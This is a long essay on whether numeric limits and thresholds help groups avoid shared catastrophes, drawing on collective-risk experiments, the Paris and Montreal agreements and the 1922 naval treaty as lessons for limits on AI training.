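When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for around 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. UNEP now projects 2.8°C, and *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in the improvement. The effect of the numeric goals is hard to isolate, because there is no case of the same treaty without them to compare against, and several other things changed at the same time.

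Updated projection methods, rather than the temperature goal, explain part of the fall in projected warming. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* attributes 0.1°C of that fall to updated methods. Cheap technology is a larger rival explanation. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in one year. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided by renewable energy and electric vehicles, and its government had industrial and security reasons to build them whatever the temperature goal. However, the effect of cheap technology is hard to separate from that of the goal, because subsidies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe helped to make solar panels cheap, and the European Union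 had adopted 2°C before most of those subsidies began.

Greenhouse gas emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement set a numeric climate goal, but it is unclear how much of the slowdown, if any, the number caused. Governments worked with a goal in words from 1992, and emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. Since 2016, growth has averaged 0.8% a year. But the Agreement also introduced pledges from nearly every country and a regular review, and China's construction boom slowed in the same period.

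Better evidence comes from the years after the Paris Agreement, when the emphasis moved from 2°C to 1.5°C but the treaty stayed the same. The implied date for net zero moved from about 2070 to about 2050, and Britain and the European Union then adopted the new date. A worldwide protest movement arose in the same two years, which makes the effect of the new goal hard to isolate. But the protesters took their demands from the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, so part of their influence can also be attributed to the goal.

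The 1.5°C goal's effect is easiest to show in pledges and court rulings, and much harder to show in emissions. Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C if governments keep every promise, including net-zero targets. Most of the effect that can be traced to the goal with any confidence is in that 0.8°C difference, which governments have promised but not yet delivered.

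## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared catastrophe

Economists can test on a small scale how knowing a numeric goal affects what people contribute. They pay people to play a game in which everyone in a group loses heavily unless the members together give up enough money. Some groups know exactly how much is enough and others have to guess, so a difference in what they give can be attributed to knowing the amount. Nobody can make the same comparison for the Paris Agreement, because it can't be rerun without its temperature goals.

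### The threshold game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without communicating. Nobody gets this money back. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

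If each player gives a fair share of €20, the group reaches the target and each player keeps a guaranteed €20. If nobody gives anything, each player has €40 at risk, worth €4 on average when the chance of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target therefore leaves players better off on average only when the chance of loss is 90%. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

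The five failures at 90% are puzzling, because those players had no reason to cheat. If the other five each give €20, a sixth who gives nothing makes the group miss its target and keeps an average of €4 instead of a certain €20. But if the others give nothing, one player with €40 cannot raise €120 and should give nothing too. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Economists call this a coordination game, in which the players all prefer the same equilibrium and only have to reach it together. A prisoners' dilemma is harder because each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone gave.

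In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Barrett (2013) blames the failures on the ban on communication and shows that a treaty would solve the game. Suppose the players contribute in a single round and all six sign up to give €20 each. If one withdraws, the treaty requires the other five to cut their contributions to €16.80 each, or €84 in total. The player who withdrew can then supply the missing €36 or accept a 90% chance of losing €40, and expects to end up with €4 either way. Staying in would leave that player with €20, so no one has a reason to withdraw.

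### Why the location of the threshold matters

Barrett's main result is about what happens when nobody knows where the threshold is. The model has *N* players. Each unit of effort costs the contributor *c* and gives every player, including the contributor, a small benefit *b*. In climate terms, *b* is the value of slightly slower warming. If the group's total effort falls short of a threshold *T*, every player loses *X*.

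Without the threshold, a player who gives a unit pays *c* and gets back *b*, while the group's combined benefit is *Nb*. If *c* is more than *b* but less than *Nb*, the players face a prisoners' dilemma, in which a self-interested player gives nothing even though the group would gain from each unit given.

Now add a known threshold, and suppose that everyone else gives a fair share of *T/N*. A player who gives nothing saves *cT/N*, forgoes *bT/N* and brings on the loss *X*. Giving only a little less than the fair share is worse still, because it saves less and brings on the same loss. The fair share is therefore the best choice whenever

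*X* ≥ (*c* − *b*)*T/N*.

A serious catastrophe meets this condition easily, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

Finally, suppose the players know only that the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width *W*, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more unit cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, which is worth *X/W* to the giver. Giving it pays only if

*b* + *X/W* ≥ *c*, or *W* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*).

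The same unit is worth *N* times as much to the group. When the range is wide, a unit can be worth its price to the group but not to the player who pays for it, so the dilemma returns. The catastrophe is as bad as before, but each unit now lowers its probability too little to deter free riding. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because risk-neutral players replace *X* with its average.

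In Barrett's own model, where each further unit of effort costs more than the last, a little uncertainty hinders coordination even more. In one example with 20 countries and a known threshold of 600 units, countries can coordinate to avoid the catastrophe if it would cost each of them at least 421. If they know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, that loss has to reach 8,703 before coordination can remove the risk. Yet the smallest loss that makes removing the risk worthwhile for the group as a whole rises only from 50 to 55.

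### 150 chips, or somewhere between 100 and 200

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing how many chips to contribute, each student made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution.

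A fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who gives none while the others give their fair share saves the €6 but forgoes a 75-cent return on the chips and loses €15 in the catastrophe, ending up €9.75 worse off. In a second version of the game, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from between 100 and 200 after everyone had chosen. In this version, giving a €1 chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. With the 5-cent return, the giver gets 20 cents for €1, while the ten students together get €2. Each student therefore gains by keeping the €1 chips, even though the group would do best to give all 200 chips.

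Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. The other two failed because one member of each gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of ten groups gave so little that the loss was inevitable, and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

Groups of students facing an uncertain threshold proposed an average total of 166 chips but gave only 77, while groups that knew the threshold proposed 152 and gave 151. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where governments agreed on a 2°C limit and then pledged too little to meet it.

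The formula above puts the dividing line for cooperation in this game at 15/(1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. To test how narrow the range must be before cooperation returns, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the game with three narrower ranges and compared the results with the earlier ones.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of a €1 chip to its giver | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
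|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the total | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the formula predicts, between a range of 10 chips and one of 20. In the 145–155 game, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the 140–160 game, no group reached even the bottom of the range, so an error of 7% either way was enough to prevent cooperation. The theory wrongly predicts that students will give nothing when the range is too wide for cooperation. Many still gave their ten cheap chips.

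An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Barrett and Dannenberg also compared a game with an uncertain threshold to one in which harm only builds up gradually, and players gave more when they risked a catastrophe. This favours talking about AI catastrophe even when nobody can say where it begins, but it doesn't support any particular figure.

### Warnings halfway through

Real negotiators start out uncertain and learn as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a version of Milinski's game that includes this uncertainty and learning, played by 240 people at an Australian university. Players had $40 each and played ten rounds, making proposals and pledges before the first and sixth. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and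 $240, and before the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

If success means reaching $120, the average of the possible thresholds, 90% of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and 30% when they did not. By comparison, half of Milinski's groups succeeded. Those groups could not communicate, so their lower success rate fits Barrett's explanation of their failures. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to $84–156 raised success only to 40%, while one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised success to 70%. With ten groups in each condition, the rise to 70% could be chance, although the rise in contributions after that warning was statistically significant.

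For AI, the range of possible danger thresholds would have to narrow a great deal. Nobody can place the start of serious danger within a factor of ten in training compute, let alone within 10%, and there are no agreed odds for the possible values. In an earlier version of this game, groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds. Some parties may also prefer the range to stay wide. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts the spread of AI among such dilemmas, distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks as science advances from uncertainty that interested parties maintain through misinformation. AI developers are well placed to maintain uncertainty this way because they hold much of the evidence about their own models.

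These experiments also bear on the fear that developers would treat a limit as permission. If knowing the number made people do less than they otherwise would, groups that knew the threshold should have given less than groups that did not. In the Magdeburg game, they gave about twice as much. But stopping at 150 chips was safe there because the threshold was 150. For the Australian groups with the narrow warning, the safe level was higher than the most prominent number. Contributions of $22 each would have reached $132 and guaranteed safety, but only two groups in ten got there. The average was $124, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of disaster. Players may have treated the old midpoint of $120 as good enough, though self-interest alone would have led them to almost the same total.

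### Groups that set their own target

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports the experiment closest to a negotiated global goal. Groups of five students held 100 chips, 25 cheap and 75 expensive. If a group's contributions missed a threshold that lay somewhere between 50 and 100 chips, each student lost €20. Each student proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the official target. The students then pledged individual contributions and made their actual contributions in two stages.

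Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, either after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end. The grades had no monetary value. The students knew the review was coming, so even a review at the end could affect their earlier choices.

Review raised students' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Targets rose significantly when the review came after the pledges or at the end, and pledges rose somewhat under all three kinds of review. Contributions did not rise significantly under any of them. The largest increase, 19%, came with review at the end and fell just short of conventional significance. That increase would matter if it were real, because the average chance of catastrophe was 62% in those groups and 84% in the groups without review.

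Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 chips gave 70 on average, while groups with lower targets gave 59. This is weak evidence that ambitious targets work, because the students chose the targets themselves and more cooperative groups may have aimed higher. There were also no groups without a target for comparison. The statistical analysis does suggest how a target could help. Higher targets went with higher pledges, higher pledges led students to expect more from the others, and students gave about 0.8 of a chip more for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average.

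This route fails easily, since one or two students who gave almost nothing in the first stage were usually enough to ruin a group, partly because the others then cut back. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found a similar split in a 2020 experiment, where messages about mood and prospects helped cooperative players keep investing when their group had fallen behind but had no effect on committed free riders.

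### Real thresholds and agreed ones

In all these games, the experimenters set the threshold and take the money when the total falls short, whatever the players agreed. If governments agreed on a ceiling of 10^27 operations for a training run, reaching it would trigger no such loss unless danger happened to begin there.

The algebra supports the sceptical view. A known threshold keeps players contributing because missing it by one unit triggers the whole loss, but negotiators cannot make the loss occur at the number they choose. A company that slightly exceeds an agreed ceiling adds a little to everyone's risk and keeps the whole commercial gain, like the student who keeps a €1 chip. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a scientific threshold because a political one would not have been credible. The students in their experiment also agreed on group targets, but contributed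 less than the targets required.

The best reply is that people can attach a loss to a number themselves. Barrett calls the threshold in his model a "gift from Mother Nature" and contrasts it with the ozone treaty, whose trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out. He also jokes that a Doomsday Machine programmed to set off a catastrophe at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the collective action problem.

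A much smaller enforcement mechanism would be enough. Suppose the students in the game with a threshold between 100 and 200 agree to give 15 chips each. The most tempting way to cheat is to keep the five expensive chips. This saves €5, forgoes 25 cents and adds five percentage points to the chance of losing €15, which costs 75 cents on average. The cheat therefore gains €4, so a fine of more than €4, if it were certain to be imposed, would keep everyone to the agreement even if the agreed number were arbitrary.

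But the group would then give exactly 150 chips and still face a 50% chance of catastrophe. The fine secures compliance, but whether compliance brings safety depends on where the real threshold lies. The fine also requires someone willing and able to impose it, which is much of what AI diplomacy currently lacks. On balance, the sceptics are right about an agreed number on its own. Such a number can produce cooperation when a penalty is attached, though the incentive comes from the penalty and the number only sets the point at which it applies.

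### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes were tiny, and the Magdeburg students could not lose their own money because the experimenters gave each of them €20 to cover losses. This is a more serious limitation than the artificial setting, because the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe had cost each student €95 instead of €15, even the 100–200 range would have fallen on the cooperative side under the formula. A government that believed AI could kill its whole population might therefore hold back out of self-interest, even without knowing where the threshold was. Such restraint depends on whether governments and companies believe the danger is real. A company that sees only a 1% chance that any such threshold exists will weigh just a hundredth of the loss against the profit from its next model.

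The students in these games decide for themselves, for an hour, and know exactly what the others gave. Governments answer to voters and industries, and a company can hide a training run more easily than a student can hide how much they gave. Barrett and Dannenberg note that national climate pledges are hard to compare because they come in different units, and that free riding generally gets worse as groups grow. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) replaces the human players with language-model agents and keeps Milinski's original sums, but the agents' play for imaginary money is poor evidence of what a cabinet or a board would do.

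The players in the main experiments also have equal resources and equal losses, which makes the burden easy to split. Inequality makes the split a source of dispute. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 experiment that gave players between €20 and €60, those with less money contributed disproportionately. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reported the same tendency in 2023. A review by Hurlstone and co-authors adds other complications, including historical responsibility, unequal exposure to the risk and harm to later generations. All of these have counterparts in AI, where a few companies in two countries hold most of the capability and everyone else shares the danger.

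AI development differs from these games in two other ways. An AI developer that goes further than its rivals may take their customers, whereas the games offer no prize for contributing the least. The players' contributions also add up, whereas some AI risk may depend only on the most capable model. In that case, a known threshold should strongly deter each developer from crossing it, because a rival's restraint could not offset its own excess. If the threshold is unknown, the whole group's safety depends on the developer most willing to gamble.

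## The ozone treaty and its adjustable targets

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from most ultraviolet radiation. The treaty is the strongest case for managing a shared danger with numeric targets. It now has 198 parties, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it, said in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5% of these chemicals.

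The treaty's numbers limit how much of the ozone-depleting substances each country may produce and consume. The parties never set a collective goal for the ozone layer comparable to the 2°C climate target, such as a thickness to restore by a certain year. The 1985 convention underlying the Protocol states its aim in words. The treaty is therefore good evidence for numeric limits, but only indirect evidence for a numeric goal.

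### How the parties count

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean circuit boards. Some ozone-depleting chemicals do more damage per kilogram than others. Scientists measure this as ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of a substance divided by the loss caused by a kilogram of CFC-11. The solvent CFC-113 has an ODP of 0.8, and halon 1301, a gas for putting out fires, has an ODP of 10.

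The treaty limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Under *Article 3* (Ozone Secretariat), each country multiplies its tonnage of each substance by that substance's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and adds up the results within each group of substances.

Suppose a country consumed 1,000 tonnes of the refrigerant CFC-12 (ODP 1) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) in the baseline year. Its weighted total is 1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400, so a 50% cut brings the limit to 700. The country can halve its use of both chemicals. If its electronics industry can't manage without CFC-113, it can keep all 500 tonnes, which count as 400, and cut CFC-12 to 300. Or it can give up CFC-113 and keep 700 tonnes of CFC-12. The damage to the ozone layer is about the same in each case, so the country can keep the uses that are hardest to replace.

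This flexibility depends on a common unit of harm, which AI lacks. Nobody can say how many operations used to train a model on biology are as dangerous as one used to train a model to write software.

### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

In the negotiations, the United States proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community, whose chemical companies were large exporters, wanted little more than a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut, a long way from either side's first choice.

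The 50% cut was too small, and no scientific finding supported that specific figure. The 1987 cuts would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the upper atmosphere. When delegates signed the treaty, scientists were still gathering the evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which a British team had reported two years earlier. The parties then tightened the limits twice in five years.

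| Meeting | Cuts in the original five CFCs for developed countries, from 1986 levels | Phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

Developing countries had more time. They had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

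The parties could move this fast because the treaty includes a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology report at least every four years. Any party can then use these reports to propose a change to the cuts or dates for a substance that the treaty already controls. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. A government that objects must comply or leave the treaty.

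The parties can also adjust the weights, which are each substance's ozone-depleting potential. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that they lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Because methyl bromide is the only substance in its group, the change reduced its calculated baseline and current consumption by the same proportion, and the required percentage cut stayed the same.

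Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, did not enter into force until August 1992. An AI agreement could copy the adjustment procedure, and the European Commission already has a comparable power to change the compute threshold in EU law. But the United States and China seem unlikely to accept a vote that could lower the limit on their most capable models.

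Rich countries did not treat the limits as permission to keep producing up to them. The European Community set itself a deadline for ending most CFC production a year ahead of the treaty's, and Article 2 expressly allows parties to take stricter measures. The rules for developing countries created a worse incentive. Their baseline was average consumption in 1995–97, a decade after the treaty was signed, so a country that used more CFCs in those years got a higher limit. China's CFC production grew in the meantime, but so did its economy, so it is hard to tell how much the baseline contributed. Nardo's fixed "Schelling date" for AI avoids this problem, as did the 1986 baseline for developed countries.

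### The state of the ozone layer

The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO, the UN's meteorological agency. The panel's next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

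The Antarctic hole still varies greatly from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, still expects the layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, and a senior scientist quoted in NOAA's announcement estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

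Governments limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals rather than the size of the ozone hole. Production is several steps removed from the harm, but a government can count it at a few factories. A limit on the hole's size would have made governments look successful in 2025 and negligent in 2026 because of the weather. Rahmstorf's objection to limits set further from the harm mattered less here, because a tonne of CFC-11 destroys about as much ozone now as it did in 1987. Training compute would not have such a stable relationship to harm.

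Counting production has also left gaps. Factories may make unlimited amounts of controlled substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5% of this feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 3.6% escapes and finds that feedstock production is rising. Without new measures, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

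The treaty does not control dichloromethane, a solvent that stays in the air for only months. Emissions from China rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. If global emissions stayed at the 2019 level, the Antarctic ozone layer could recover about five years later than it would with no dichloromethane emissions.

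### The warming that ODP did not count

Companies that followed the rules caused a larger side effect. Many replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and have an ODP of zero, so countries could use as much of them as they liked. But many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, has a global warming potential of 1,430, meaning that over a century a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 1,430 tonnes of CO2.

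Switching from CFC-12 to HFC-134a still cut the warming from each tonne by 87%, since the treaty gives CFC-12 a global warming potential of 10,900. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that by 2016, HFC consumption was rising by 10–15% a year, partly because more people were buying air conditioners. At 12% a year, consumption doubles in about six years.

That October, in the Rwandan capital Kigali, the parties agreed to bring HFCs into the treaty. They weighted HFCs by global warming potential because every HFC has an ODP of zero. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, must cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India must cut them by 85% by 2047. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

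The Secretariat estimates that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It expects the cuts to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. Although ODP ignored climate effects, the treaty did the climate far more good than harm. The Protocol's earlier controls achieved more than the amendment is expected to, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment estimated that those controls would avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world in which use of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3–3.5% a year. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, credit the Protocol with avoiding more warming than any other treaty.

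The parties had used a measure of one harm to choose among products that also caused another. This differs from the usual Goodhart effect, because ODP remained an accurate measure of ozone loss and the chemical companies had no need to manipulate it. A limit on AI training compute could have a similar side effect if developers moved their effort into methods the limit did not count.

The correction was also slow. Governments had listed HFCs as greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the Kigali negotiations took seven years and the amendment entered into force only in 2019. Twenty-three of the 198 parties still have not ratified it. At the growth rate Nardo reported, the largest AI training runs would become about 3,200 times bigger in seven years.

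### Why the limits worked

The treaty's numeric limits alone can't explain its success, because the same kind of limit worked better for some chemicals than for others. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, apart from exempt uses. California's strawberry growers had no good alternative for treating their soil, and the US government obtained exemptions for them for more than a decade after that. CFCs disappeared faster because most users could replace them at modest cost, and some electronics companies even saved money when they stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113.

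The limits were partly responsible for the substitutes. The American company Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, mostly stopped looking for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely and CFCs were cheap. It resumed the work when controls became likely. Once there was a dated limit, Du Pont and its competitors could be sure that customers would need whatever they developed.

AI fits the ozone precedent least well on the availability of substitutes. People who buy a refrigerator want cold food and don't care whether the coolant contains chlorine. A safety limit on AI, however, might have to restrict the very capability that buyers of advanced models want. Narrow systems could replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting protein shapes, but they would not satisfy a company that wants a model that can do most office work.

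Concentrated production made the ozone limits easier to negotiate and enforce. Du Pont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. China accounts for more than half of the ozone-depleting substances phased out by developing countries, according to a Chinese official quoted in Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). The most advanced AI also comes from a handful of companies in two countries, so an AI limit could have the same advantage, at least for now. However, Du Pont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, often at a higher price, while an AI company that accepts a limit has nothing comparable to sell.

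The treaty also bars parties from trading in controlled substances with countries that stay out. Barrett gives these trade measures much of the credit for the treaty's success. The more countries joined, the more markets an outsider lost, so joining became the better choice for each country once enough others had done so. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips, which few companies can make. This could bring in smaller countries, but it would put less pressure on the United States. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, and US companies would be among the first that a limit would have to restrain.

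China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992 because richer parties had agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, about $230 million a year. An AI fund could pay for testing laboratories or for access to models in poorer countries, but it could not plausibly make up for the profits that leading developers would forgo.

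Self-interest made the ozone treaty and its adjustable targets easier to agree on. In the late 1980s, American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worth the cost even if the United States acted alone. No government can make that calculation for AI without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Another advantage of the ozone treaty over an AI limit is that outsiders can check reported figures against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The check is still incomplete. Measured levels of HFC-23, an especially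 potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report, and in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. But scientists can at least tell that some emissions are missing from the reports. A secret training run releases nothing that a foreign laboratory could sample, and although outsiders can spot a large data centre by satellite, they can't see what its computers are calculating.

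## Tonnage limits on warships, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the weight of British, American, Japanese, French and Italian warships until the end of 1936. Its limits provide the best historical evidence on the fears that developers will build up to whatever an AI limit allows and compete in whatever it leaves out.

### The end of the battleship race

After the First World War, the winners began competing to build warships. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, reports that at the start of 1919 Britain had 42 battleships and battlecruisers in service, the United States 16 and Japan 14. If all three completed the ships they had already authorised, Britain would have 43 by 1923–24, the United States 35 and Japan 22, and the American ships would be newer and more heavily armed than the British.

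In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington with a list of ships for each navy to scrap. He proposed that nobody start a new battleship for ten years, and that the American, British and Japanese battle fleets be kept at a ratio of 5:5:3. The final treaty stayed close to his plan (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

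| Country | Permitted total (tons) | Ships kept in 1922 | Hughes's list for scrapping or cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 (500,650 tons) | 30 (846,000 tons) |
| Britain | 525,000 | 22 (580,450 tons) | 23 (583,000 tons) |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 (301,320 tons) | 25, some of them only planned |

France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. Britain could exceed its total at first with older ships because the totals applied to replacements. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons, so Britain and the United States would eventually have 15 full-size ships each and Japan nine.

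All three governments had reasons to stop building. American voters were tired of military spending, Britain was short of money, and the head of Japan's delegation thought his country would lose an arms race. But none would stop alone. Britain ordered four battlecruisers in 1921 partly to have something to bargain with. That same year, the US Senate called for a naval conference and voted extra money for warships in a single compromise. The agreed totals let each government stop building without falling behind the others.

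The parties also had different first choices for the ratio. The US Navy's senior advisers wanted Japan held to 50% of the American fleet, while Japanese naval doctrine required 70%. The parties settled on 60%. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that nobody had calculated what the balance in the Pacific required, and called the ratio "a practical principle of easy application". This is close to Schelling's description of a focal point.

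However, the powers were able to agree on the number partly because they also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific, which left Japan dominant in its own waters. It also helped that American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept.

### Treaty cruisers

Hughes wanted to apply the same ratio to cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that protected trade and scouted for the fleet. Britain refused, arguing that the number it needed depended on the length of its trade routes, not on what other navies had. France also objected. The treaty therefore did not limit the number of cruisers, but it limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain suggested these figures because they allowed it to keep its new Hawkins class. They also suited ships that the American and Japanese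 navies were already considering, and the delegates adopted them with little debate.

The 10,000-ton limit also separated cruisers from battleships. Any warship above it, or with guns larger than 8 inches, counted as a battleship unless it was an aircraft carrier, and almost no navy could start building a battleship for ten years. A navy could make a cruiser as heavy as it liked up to 10,000 tons, but exceeding the limit would make the ship illegal.

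Most of the cruisers that Britain built during the war displaced roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tons, and the newest American class about 7,000. After 1922, all five navies ordered cruisers at or near 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which became known as treaty cruisers. Japan planned its Furutaka class before the treaty at about 7,000 tons, but a few years later it declared its Nachi class at 10,000. Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet in the war, pointed out that the limit had immediately made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and enforced 10,000 tons as the standard (*New Cruisers*, New Zealand newspaper article, 1927, Papers Past).

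Most designers saved on armour to fit heavy guns and powerful engines within the new ships' weight limit. In 1931 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Britain would build no more of the type, which it called a hybrid "born of political expediency" (Papers Past's *Hybrid Cruisers*). Hall adds that treaty cruisers were of little use in the Second World War because they were designed for gun duels, and few took place.

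Competition had partly moved from battleships to cruisers, much as some people expect a limit on AI pretraining to move effort into reinforcement learning. By a rough measure, though, more of the competition had stopped than moved. By 1930 the United States planned to have 23 treaty cruisers, or about 230,000 tons. That was about 27% of the battleship tonnage on Hughes's list for the American navy, and a larger share if the list's 15 obsolete ships are excluded.

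The treaty also encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers, which would make battleships obsolete. Carriers were the only ships above 10,000 tons that most designers could work on during the ten-year pause, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. The treaty limited carriers too, but the powers had negotiated hardest over battleship tonnage, which by 1941 was a poor measure of naval strength.

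### Weighing a ship without its fuel

A limit in tons needs a rule for weighing ships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog about warships, the United States objected to counting fuel because American ships needed a lot of it to cross the Pacific. The delegates settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The *Pensacola*, the first American treaty cruiser, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and weighed 11,512 tons fully loaded, so about a fifth of its full weight did not count.

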